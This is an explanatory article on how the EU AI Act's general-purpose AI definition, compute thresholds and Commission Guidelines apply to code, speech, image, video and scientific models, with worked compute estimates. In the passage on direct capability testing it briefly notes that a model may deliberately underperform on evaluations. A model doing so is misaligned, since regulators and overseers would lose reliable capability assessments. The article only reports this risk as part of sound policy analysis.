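# Code, Media, Scientific and Distilled Models Under the EU Definition of General-Purpose AI

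## What is a general-purpose AI model in EU law, and what must its provider do?

The EU's general law on artificial intelligence is the Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its provisions concern AI systems, which are finished products such as software that ranks job applicants or a chatbot with its screen, settings and filters. Chapter V concerns the trained models on which companies build those products, and covers only "general-purpose AI models". The supplier of such a model, called its "provider", has duties that suppliers of other models do not.

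The rules for AI systems depend on how they are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk, ranging from banned practices such as social scoring, through high-risk uses such as scoring exams or sorting CVs, to uses with minimal or no risk. A general-purpose model has no single use to classify, because developers can build the same language model into a tutoring program, a legal search tool and a customer helpline. The people who trained the model may never hear of these products, yet the developers depend on the model's provider for information about what it can and cannot do. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on such models. Parliament and Council added one during the negotiations, by which time ChatGPT had made large language models the obvious example.

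### Some technical background

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train once, on broad data, and then adapt to many tasks. The usual training method is self-supervision, in which the network learns from unlabelled data by predicting hidden parts of it, such as the next word of a sentence. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb for language models is six FLOP per parameter per token of training text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with ten billion parameters on two trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

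Biological sequence models apply much the same methods to proteins, DNA or RNA. The network learns, for instance, to restore hidden amino acids, and it can then predict a protein's properties or generate new sequences. In distillation, developers make a small "student" model by training it on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can acquire much of the teacher's skill with a fraction of the computation, so size and compute are imperfect guides to what a model can do.

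### The words of Article 3(63)

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the Act's original 68 definitions. Point 63 defines a general-purpose AI model, but none of the 68 defines "AI model" on its own, "generality" or "task", so the scope of point 63 depends almost entirely on how a few ordinary words are read.

The model must display "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct ...". The "and" suggests that a model has to meet both conditions, but it is unclear what the first adds, since a model that does many different things well would already seem to be general. A model is most likely to meet one condition but not the other when its tasks all lie in one field. For example, a protein model might predict a structure, estimate the effect of a mutation and propose a new enzyme. Those could count as distinct tasks even if the model is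 not general in any significant sense. The text does not settle this point, which causes much of the uncertainty about scientific models.

"Competently" requires a minimum level of quality, but the Act does not specify that level. A small model that responds to any request but fails at most tasks does not clearly qualify.

Others must also be able to integrate the model "into a variety of downstream systems or applications", meaning those closer to the user in the supply chain. A model tied to one device might fail this condition, but most models that reach the market would probably meet it, because anyone who can download a model, or call it over the internet through a programming interface, can build it into a product.

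The definition also mentions training on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", but only as an example, because the phrase follows the words "including where". A model trained in some other way can still qualify. *General-purpose AI models*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, puts the phrase first when it splits the definition into four parts, so a quick reader could mistake it for a requirement.

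Point 63 ends with an exception for models "used for research, development or prototyping activities", which applies only until the provider places the model on the market. Under Article 3, that happens when the provider first supplies the model in the Union as part of its business, whether or not anyone pays, so giving a model away does not by itself keep it outside the Act.

Point 63 does not mention danger, training compute, the number of parameters or the kind of output. Whether a model is dangerous, for example because it could help someone design a toxin, therefore does not affect whether it is general-purpose.

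### What the recitals add

The preamble to an EU regulation contains numbered recitals, which give the legislators' reasons. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify a departure from the provisions. Recitals 97, 98 and 99 are relevant to the definition, but they do not all support the same reading of it.

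*Recital 97*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy, bases the definition on function, specifically "the generality and the capability to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks". It lists self-supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning as typical training methods, which confirms that self-supervision is optional. It also lists software libraries, programming interfaces, downloads and physical copies as ways of placing a model on the market.

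*Recital 98*, from the same Mishcon de Reya collection, states that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision at scale, "should be considered to display significant generality" and to perform a wide range of tasks. Taken alone, that sentence would cover a protein model with several billion parameters, since developers train such models by self-supervision on very large collections of sequences. But the recital presents the parameter count as one sign of generality among others, and no recital can remove the article's requirement that the model actually perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Recital 98 is still the best text in the Act for arguing that large scientific models are covered.

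*Recital 99*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls large generative models "a typical example" of a general-purpose AI model because they allow flexible generation of content "in the form of text, audio, images or video". The example does not limit the definition to such models, but it shows that the legislators had language and media in mind, which are quite different from outputs such as amino-acid sequences or tomorrow's air pressure.

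To give companies a test they could apply, the Commission adopted an indicative criterion in its Guidelines of July 2025. A model meets it if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Guidelines allow for exceptions both among models that meet the criterion and among those that don't. The Guidelines are not binding either. The Commission acknowledges in its answers to common questions about them that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it will base its own enforcement on its own reading.

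### What the provider owes

A provider's duties depend on whether its model falls outside the definition, falls within it, or falls within it and also carries "systemic risk".

| Duty on the provider | Model outside the definition | General-purpose AI model | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
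| Copyright policy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | No | No | Yes |

Article 53 sets out the basic duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider must keep technical documentation up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers. This documentation covers the model's design, training, testing, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The provider must give separate documentation to companies that want to build on the model, so that they understand its limits and can meet their own obligations. It must also have a copyright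 policy that, among other things, identifies and respects rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining, and it must publish a summary of the training content using an AI Office template. Providers of some openly released models are exempt from the two documentation duties, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary.

These duties concern transparency and copyright. The documentation must include the results of the provider's evaluations, but Article 53 does not require the provider to look for dangerous capabilities or to act on any it finds.

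The safety duties begin with artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, which requires the provider to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model cause harm. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level, whether they arise from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware that holds it against attack. Providers in either tier can show that they comply by relying on the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 or by other adequate means.

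A general-purpose AI model enters this upper tier either through its capabilities, which the Act presumes are sufficient above 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute, or by a decision of the Commission. Both routes apply only to general-purpose AI models. Article 51, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, begins "A general-purpose AI model shall be classified" as one with systemic risk if it meets either test. The Act also defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", and high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown.

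Suppose a company releases a model that can only design working viral genomes. As Article 51 is worded, the Commission cannot place the model in the upper tier, however alarming its results, unless it first meets the definition in point 63. If it does not, its provider has no duty under Chapter V to evaluate it, mitigate its risks or report incidents. Products that contain the model could still fall under the Act's rules for systems, but those rules apply to particular products and uses, and downloadable weights may never become part of a product. The definition therefore determines which models the Act's safety duties can cover, as well as which providers must supply documentation.

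### Dates and enforcement

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office has had full powers to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now request information, require measures to reduce a risk, order a recall and impose fines, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) sets out. Article 101 of the Act caps the fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so classification is not yet pressing for many models from 2023 and 2024.

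The AI Office used its new powers to send its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models before the authorities. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office expects companies to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for general purpose and for systemic risk. The provider must make this assessment first, because the Act has no licensing procedure in which an authority would classify a model before release. A company that wrongly concludes that its model is too specialised to qualify may hear nothing until someone complains. The AI Office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers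 and for reports from companies that build on others' models.

### The 2026 amendment

The EU amended the Act for the first time in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley. It does not change the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3, point 63. Its only changes to Article 3 are a rewritten definition of "safety component" and two new definitions of company size. Its only change to Chapter V concerns codes of practice. The Commission must still assess whether a code is adequate, and must publish that assessment, but it can no longer approve a code by a formal implementing act.

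The Commission also keeps its power to adjust the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Changing the definition in Article 3(63) would need another regulation from Parliament and Council, because the Commission has no such power over it.

Other parts of the amendment make classification matter somewhat more. The AI Office now exclusively supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose AI model when the same corporate group makes both, except in regulated products, law enforcement and some other fields. Whether a model meets point 63 can therefore determine whether the AI Office or a national authority supervises the product built on it. The European Parliament and Council also postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until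 then, a high-risk product built on a specialised model can reach the market with neither Chapter V nor those requirements applying to it.

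## How does the Commission decide which models are general-purpose?

The definition in Article 3(63) gives providers nothing they can easily measure. Section 2.1 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out a working test based on two properties that a provider can check without evaluating the model: how much computation was used to train it and what kind of output it produces. The Commission ruled out a list of capabilities and tasks as not feasible, because these models have too many uses.

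### The procedure

The provider first estimates the training compute. If it exceeds 10^23 FLOP, the provider then checks whether the model generates language, or generates images or video from text. Speech counts as language, and code counts as text. A model must pass both checks to meet the indicative criterion, so a model that produces only measurements or molecular structures fails regardless of its training compute.

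The last step, in paragraph 20, allows exceptions to the criterion based on the wording of the Act. A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it lacks significant generality or cannot competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that fails the criterion is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it has significant generality and can competently perform such a range of tasks.

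The Commission's own examples suggest that such cases are less rare than the word implies. Of the nine models it describes as outside the definition, six meet the criterion and are excluded only at this last step, because they do one narrow job such as transcribing speech or sharpening images. The Commission gives no example of the opposite case, a model that fails the criterion but is still general-purpose. Specialised scientific models can come within the definition only by that route, so their providers have the least guidance.

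The Commission also does not specify what evidence would establish an exception or who must produce it. An earlier draft treated the result as a "rebuttable presumption", which made clear that the result stood unless someone had evidence against it. The final text replaces the presumption with a weaker term, perhaps because the Act creates a presumption for the systemic-risk tier, at 10^25 FLOP, but not for the basic definition.

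### Counting the operations

For the 10^23 test, training compute means the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. A wider count, which also includes work such as generating non-public synthetic data, applies only to the 10^25 threshold. Providers may use any estimation method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. They should document their assumptions. The annex to the Guidelines describes two common methods.

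One method works from the model's design. For large language models of the ordinary "dense" kind, which use all their parameters on every token, the formula is the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

with C for training compute, P for parameters and D for training tokens. The six has a simple origin. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

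The European Commission applies the formula to several real but unnamed models. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Model D has 1.54 billion parameters and saw 18 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.54 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP

Model A is about two and a half times the size of Model D, but it is below the threshold and Model D is above it because Model D's developers trained their model on more than five times as much text.

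The other method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that speed the chips achieved. Model B, an image generator, took 200,000 chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. At a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission rounds to 10^23.

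All eight reference models in the annex have somewhere around one billion parameters:

| Model | Parameters | Basis of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| B (images) | 1 billion | 200,000 chip-hours | about 10^23 |
| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| D | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10^23 |
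| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| G | 2.6 billion | about 10 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| H | 1 billion | 370,000 chip-hours | 6.5 × 10^23 |

The Commission presents the criterion as building on recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. But the recital and the criterion give different results for two of the eight models. Model A has almost four billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, a large amount of data by most standards, but it fails the criterion. Model C has too few parameters for the recital but passes the criterion. Since neither text is binding, the provider of a model like A would have to apply Article 3(63) and assess what the model can do.

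If an estimate may be off by 30%, a model estimated at between about 7.7 × 10^22 and 1.4 × 10^23 could be on either side of the threshold. Models B and C are both in that range.

The two methods can also give different results. Model H has one billion parameters, so it would have to be trained on about 108 trillion tokens for the design formula to give 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, three times as many as any other model in the annex. It is more likely that the chips ran at well under the assumed 50% utilisation, or spent part of their time on something other than updating Model H's parameters. Model H might therefore be much closer to the threshold than its figure in the table.

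### Why language, images and video?

The European Commission's criterion covers models that generate language because they can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view no other medium confers such a wide range of capabilities. The Commission accepts that image and video models typically do less, but includes them because a user can ask for almost any picture in words. This flexibility can "readily accommodate a wide range of distinct tasks", a phrase close to the wording of recital 99.

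The argument for language is persuasive. People can put a legal question, a recipe or a mathematical proof into words, so a model that handles words well can attempt most work that people do in writing. The argument for images is weaker, because drawing whatever the user describes could just as well count as one task with many results. A critic could fairly ask why a wide range of pictures amounts to a wide range of tasks when a wide range of proteins does not, and the Commission does not discuss that comparison.

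This reasoning, like Article 3(63) itself, is about breadth and not about danger.

### From 10^22 to 10^23

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which ran from 22 April to 22 May 2025, first proposed to presume that a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and was trained with more than 10^22 FLOP. The threshold was later raised tenfold, to 10^23 FLOP. For a language model with one billion parameters, this increased the training text needed to cross the threshold from about 1.7 trillion tokens to about 17 trillion.

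The lower figure came from four reference models. Two of them were language models of about one billion parameters, trained with only 2 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The final annex leaves out those two, keeps the other two as Models A and B, and adds six language models, all above 10^23 FLOP. The Commission explains in a footnote that it considered some of the earlier examples unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover, because non-commercial actors such as academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research.

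That explanation is partly convincing, because the duties apply only to those who place a model on the market. But it concerns who trained the models, whereas Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model by what it can do. A company could train and sell a model exactly like one of the two that the Commission dropped, and the new line would exclude it unless someone made the case for an exception.

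The list of media also changed. The April draft did not presume that a model trained only on speech was general-purpose, although the AI Office gave an example of one that should count because benchmarks showed it performing a range of tasks similar to that of text models. The final criterion covers speech directly, adds video, and narrows "images" to images made from text. The law firm Orrick, which compares the two versions in *EU Commission* (2025), expects the Guidelines to keep changing with the technology.

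### Measuring generality directly

An alternative is to test what a model can do. The AI Office considered this in April 2025 and called benchmarks "too immature" to support a reliable criterion. In the final text, the Commission leaves open the possibility of taking benchmarks into account later.

Outside experts have considered what such a test might look like. On 14 October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, announced six reports on general-purpose models by external experts. The experts' work had also informed the Guidelines. The reports give the experts' opinions, not the Commission's position.

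The report most relevant to the basic definition is by Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*. They start from a list of 14 cognitive abilities, derived partly from research on human intelligence, and select four groups as most relevant:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
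- quantitative and logical reasoning

To measure these abilities, Burden and colleagues recommend ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a battery of more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model follows written rubrics to grade how much each question demands of each ability, since a question may require little searching but difficult arithmetic. Evaluators then give the questions to the model being tested. The tested model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, excluding questions that demand more of some other ability. Finally, the evaluators combine the scores by averaging them or by counting how many abilities reach a set level.

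Burden and colleagues leave the passing score to policymakers, but they tried several, mostly between 3 and 4.5, on 15 language models. The averaging method made little difference, while the passing score changed the result a great deal. These are some of the average scores:

| Model | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.61 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.73 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 |
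| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 |

Even a passing score of 3 would exclude GPT-3.5-Turbo, which ran ChatGPT in 2023, when Parliament and Council were negotiating the chapter on general-purpose models. It would also exclude the one-billion-parameter Llama model by a wide margin, although the Commission based its compute threshold on models of about that size. Burden and colleagues suggest that a score of 4.0 fits regulatory expectations and captures models such as GPT-4o. By their own averages, however, GPT-4o would narrowly fail, while a distilled model with 14 billion parameters would pass. The method seems able to rank language models, but these passing scores are much too high for a definition that legislators meant to cover ordinary language models as well as the best ones.

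The framework would probably not classify many specialised models as general-purpose either. Early on, evaluators exclude any model that cannot receive instructions for flexible tasks. These instructions can be a few worked examples rather than words, so a scientific model that adapts to examples might pass this step. Evaluators would then test its comprehension and reasoning, but they would have to convert the tests into a form the model can process and answer. Burden and colleagues accept that some models' outputs are too limited to show competence in any of the four groups.

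Direct testing is also harder to run than a compute estimate. Burden and colleagues want to calibrate the scale against people, so that about one person in a thousand could answer a level 3 question. Confirming the higher levels directly would take around 100,000 participants, so they propose extrapolating from easier questions. They also warn that a model may have seen the questions during training, or may deliberately underperform. Deliberate underperformance is a serious problem here because a provider that wants to avoid the duties would benefit from a low score.

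### Is compute a good enough proxy?

The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It defends using compute mainly on the practical grounds that many companies, some of them small, have to find out whether the rules apply to them and need conditions that are simple to check. A developer who knows the size of a model and of its training data can calculate the compute in a minute.

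Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, had already argued that compute was the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve regulatory attention, because it correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Heim, make a more limited claim in a report also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, part of the Joint Research Centre's collection. They still regard compute as the best proxy available before a model's release, but they find that its link with capability has weakened. Developers now get large gains from synthetic data and from letting a model reason for longer when it answers, and the compute used to answer is not part of training.

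Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time. They advise against using them to track a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach it. Their advice concerns the 10^25 threshold and fits the law fairly well there, since the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The basic definition instead sets a fixed standard, "significant generality", so the 10^23 threshold has to track a fixed level, a use for which they consider compute less suitable.

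It is also unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. The Commission chose 10^23 because that was the typical training compute, in 2025, for models with one billion parameters and a large amount of training data. If developers train small models on ever more text, the typical figure will rise, and by the same reasoning the threshold should rise too. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they allow a model to become equally general with less compute.

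Other critics object to using numerical thresholds at all. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that the thresholds depart from the principle that law should not favour one technical design over another. They expect compute to become a poor proxy for risk as distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models improve, and they ask the AI Office to reconsider the role of compute. Their think tank, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, received support for the project from Amazon and Microsoft, which have an interest in how the Act treats models, though the authors state that the views are their own. The neutrality argument applies to the 10^23 threshold, and at least as strongly to the list of media, which makes the outcome depend directly on the kind of output. The argument about risk applies only partly to the 10^23 threshold, because that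 threshold is a proxy for generality.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) go further in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They argue that general-purpose models have so many uses that a regulator who targets the models themselves can rely on little except technical properties such as size and compute. These are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm, so Wang and colleagues would regulate uses and impacts instead and keep technical proxies to a minimum. This is an argument against having a chapter like Chapter V at all, but it does not help the Commission, which has to apply the chapter that Parliament and Council adopted and needs a way to tell which models it covers.

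The compute test is a reasonable first filter for language models. It mostly misclassifies small models near the threshold, and a provider included by mistake mainly has extra paperwork and can still argue for an exception. The threshold matters less for specialised models than critics suggest, because the kind of output many of them produce would exclude them at any threshold.

### Revision and the Court of Justice

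The Commission can change its approach without new legislation. Section 6 of the Guidelines allows it to amend or withdraw them in light of practical experience, technological developments, enforcement cases or rulings of the Court of Justice. No amended version had appeared by early December 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), in an update of 30 July, still gives 10^23 FLOP as the threshold. The update gives two different 2026 dates for the Guidelines, but the European Commission dates them to 18 July 2025. A review may still come. The AI Office presented a survey of recent technological developments, one of the Section 6 grounds for review, to the Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November 2026, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

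The Court of Justice has the final word on Article 3(63), so a provider that relies on the Commission's criterion cannot be sure the Court would agree with it. The Court could hold that a model is general-purpose even if it was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP or produces neither language nor pictures.

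## Do code, speech, image and video models count?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count code as text and speech as audio, in two consecutive footnotes. A company therefore cannot argue that a model trained only on software, or only on recorded voices, has the wrong kind of output. If the model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, the company can only argue that it is too narrow to be general-purpose. Most of the hard cases in code, speech, images and video depend on that exception.

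### Code

In April 2025 the AI Office regarded programming as a narrow skill. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) gave the example of a model trained only on code using 10^23 FLOP, ten times the threshold then proposed. The AI Office thought the provider might rebut the presumption that the model was general-purpose because it could "only competently perform a narrow set of tasks (coding)". The final guidelines omit this example but keep the accompanying ones on transcription and upscaling.

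The Commission did not explain the omission. It may have stopped thinking of coding as narrow, or found the example unrealistic, since developers of code models usually include ordinary text in the training data so that the models can follow instructions. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers that predates the Guidelines, supports including code models. It says a model can be general even if its developers made it "particularly good at a specific task" or at several tasks in one domain. But that description fits a general model with extra training in code better than a model that can only write code.

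A code model could be called narrow because it produces only programs, so it is no use to someone who wants a contract summarised. But a program can do almost anything a computer can do, and users might ask for a tax calculator, a statistical test or a game. The Commission accepts a similar argument for images, where one form of output serves many purposes, and the argument is at least as strong for programs.

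Whether a code model counts as general-purpose depends largely on what it does with code. A completion model takes no instructions and only predicts the rest of a line or function in a programmer's editor. A coding agent might receive a bug report in ordinary English, search the project for the cause, plan a change, write it, run the tests and explain the result. Reading, planning and explaining are useful well outside programming, so there is a much stronger case for calling the agent general-purpose.

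Developers have published enough about three code models from 2025 to estimate their training compute with the formula of six operations per parameter per token:

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mellum-4b-base | JetBrains | 4 billion | just over 4 trillion | about 10^23 |
| Seed-Coder-8B | ByteDance | 8 billion | 6 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
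| Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B | Alibaba | 480 billion, of which 35 billion active | 7.5 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 |

JetBrains, a Czech maker of programming tools, calls Mellum a "focal model", meant to do one thing well, which is code completion. The design formula puts it almost exactly on the compute threshold. According to the model card, training took about 20 days on 256 Nvidia H200 chips. At a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, the hardware method gives 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the design formula's result. The two estimates would agree if the chips ran at about 22% of their peak speed, which is plausible for a small model. The discrepancy does not matter if Mellum can only complete code, because it would fail the criterion below the threshold and qualify for the exception above it.

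Seed-Coder is the closest of the three to the AI Office's abandoned example. ByteDance left out much of the general web text that language models usually learn from, and its technical report acknowledges that this made the model weaker at general language tasks. But the version tuned to follow instructions can write, edit, debug and reason about programs. Seed-Coder is probably a general-purpose AI model, though its provider could reasonably contest that. The provider would have to argue that these abilities amount to one narrow set of tasks, an argument the Commission removed from its own text.

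Qwen3-Coder is a much clearer case, because it is general-purpose on any likely reading of the definition. Alibaba reports that about 70% of its training data was code. The other 30% would account for roughly 4.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is enough to pass the threshold. Alibaba also trained the model to work as an agent that uses tools over many steps, and says it aimed to preserve the model's general and mathematical abilities.

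Qwen3-Coder's compute is easy to overestimate because the model is a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network processes each token. The European Commission noted in its consultation draft that the relevant number is the parameters active in each pass. The formula in the final annex uses total parameters and applies only to dense models. Putting all 480 billion parameters into that formula would give 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the threshold for systemic risk.

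There is rarely doubt that a large code model passes the threshold of 10^23 FLOP, even though many developers do not publish their token counts. Mistral, for example, has not published one for Devstral 2, its 123-billion-parameter code model of December 2025. But a dense model of that size passes the threshold after training on about 136 billion tokens, less than 1% of the text used for the Commission's 1.5-billion-parameter Model D.

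Some code models begin as general ones. Alibaba made the largest version of Qwen2.5-Coder (2024), with 32 billion parameters, by training its own general model on another 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. This extra training took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the April draft, further training by the same company created a distinct model if it used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, so Alibaba could have argued that the code version, judged separately, was too narrow to be general-purpose. That argument is harder to make under the final text, in which the European Commission treats everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. However, the Commission explains this rule mainly by its effect on documentation and risk assessment, and does not address whether a specialised version can stop being general-purpose. If a company starts from someone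 else's base model, its duties depend on how much compute it adds.

None of these classifications depends on whether the model could help an attacker find and exploit software flaws, although that is the main hazard of a capable code model.

### Speech and audio

The European Commission gives four examples of audio models that are outside the definition. Each took 10^24 FLOP to train, ten times the threshold, and each generates language of some sort:

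| Purpose of the model | Language it generates | Where the words come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcribing speech | Text | The recording |
| Generating speech from text | Speech | The user's text |
| Generating music from prompts that include lyrics | Sung words | The user's lyrics |
| Generating sound effects | Speech of low quality | The model |

All four exclusions are conditional. A transcription model is outside the definition if transcription is all it can do competently. The same model would meet the definition if it turned out to answer questions well, even if its provider never advertised that ability.

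Transcription, speech synthesis and music models mostly reproduce words that someone else has chosen. The Commission gives language special weight because it is used to communicate, store knowledge and reason, but these models generate language without using it for those purposes. The law firm Bird & Bird seems to read the music example this way, stressing in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* that the user "must still provide the lyrics". A model that composed both words and melody from a request for "a song about moving house" would have a better claim to being general-purpose, although writing lyrics might add only one task. If a music service had a separate language model write the lyrics, the music model would be no more general than one that relies on the user's lyrics.

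The sound-effects model differs because it produces words of its own. The Commission discounts them because their content does not stay consistent "over the course of a brief conversation". This is one of the few indications of what "competently" requires, and it suggests that a speech model must be able to hold a coherent conversation before its speech counts in favour of generality.

Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory in Paris, released Moshi in 2024. The model listens and speaks at the same time, and users can talk to it about any subject. Kyutai first trained a text model with 7 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens, which took about 8.8 × 10^22 FLOP. It then trained the model on 7 million hours of audio, divided into 12.5 steps per second. One pass through that audio adds about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, for a total of about 10^23 FLOP.

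Moshi is therefore on the threshold, and its competence is also open to question. In Kyutai's tests, it correctly answered 23% of a set of spoken trivia questions, while the underlying text model answered 56% in writing. Moshi clearly attempts a wide range of tasks, so a provider who wanted to exclude a model like it from the definition would have to argue that it does too many of them badly. That argument will weaken as speech models improve.

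OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 (2023) is a harder case. It transcribes speech in about 100 languages, translates it into English, identifies the language and detects whether anyone is speaking at all. OpenAI trained it with two passes through 5 million hours of audio in pieces of 30 seconds, or about 1.2 billion pieces. The network converts each piece into 1,500 positions. Even if all 1.55 billion parameters processed every position, which overstates the work, the total would be

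6 × (1.55 × 10^9) × 1,500 × (1.2 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP

Whisper is well below the threshold, but a larger successor with the same abilities could exceed it. Its provider would then have to explain why four functions are not a wide range. Translation is the hardest to reconcile with that argument, because the model has to choose the words and a translation product has different customers from a transcription product. But all four functions only report something about a recording. A user cannot ask Whisper what the speaker forgot to mention or tell it to draft a reply. The successor would probably remain outside the definition, by analogy with the Commission's music model, which counts as narrow even though its output can vary greatly.

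Like Whisper, Voxtral, which Mistral released in July 2025, transcribes, translates and identifies languages. It also answers questions about a recording, summarises it, triggers actions in other software and handles written text. The larger version has 24 billion parameters, so its training compute would pass 10^23 FLOP after about 700 billion tokens. Voxtral is very likely a general-purpose AI model, even if a company buys it only to transcribe meetings.

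A speech synthesiser that can only turn text into speech is outside the definition, even if fraudsters could use it to imitate a person's voice from a short sample.

### Images and video

Text-to-image and text-to-video models also meet the criterion above 10^23 FLOP, but the European Commission writes only that they "may nevertheless be considered" general-purpose. Developers of image and video models often report chip-hours rather than tokens, so the hardware method is the easier one to apply. These estimates assume 50% utilisation, as the Commission does:

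| Model | Developer, year | Makes | Chip-hours | Training compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z-Image | Alibaba, 2025 | Images from text | 314,000 (H800) | 5.6 × 10^23 |
| Seaweed-7B | ByteDance, 2025 | Video from text or images | 665,000 (H100) | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | Stability AI, 2023 | Video from an image | 200,000 (A100) | 1.1 × 10^23 |

Z-Image would fall below the threshold only if its training chips had run at less than 9% of their peak speed, which is unlikely. It makes photographs, posters and readable text, so there is no obvious basis for an exception. Seaweed-7B also meets the criterion by a wide margin, and would count once ByteDance placed it on the EU market.

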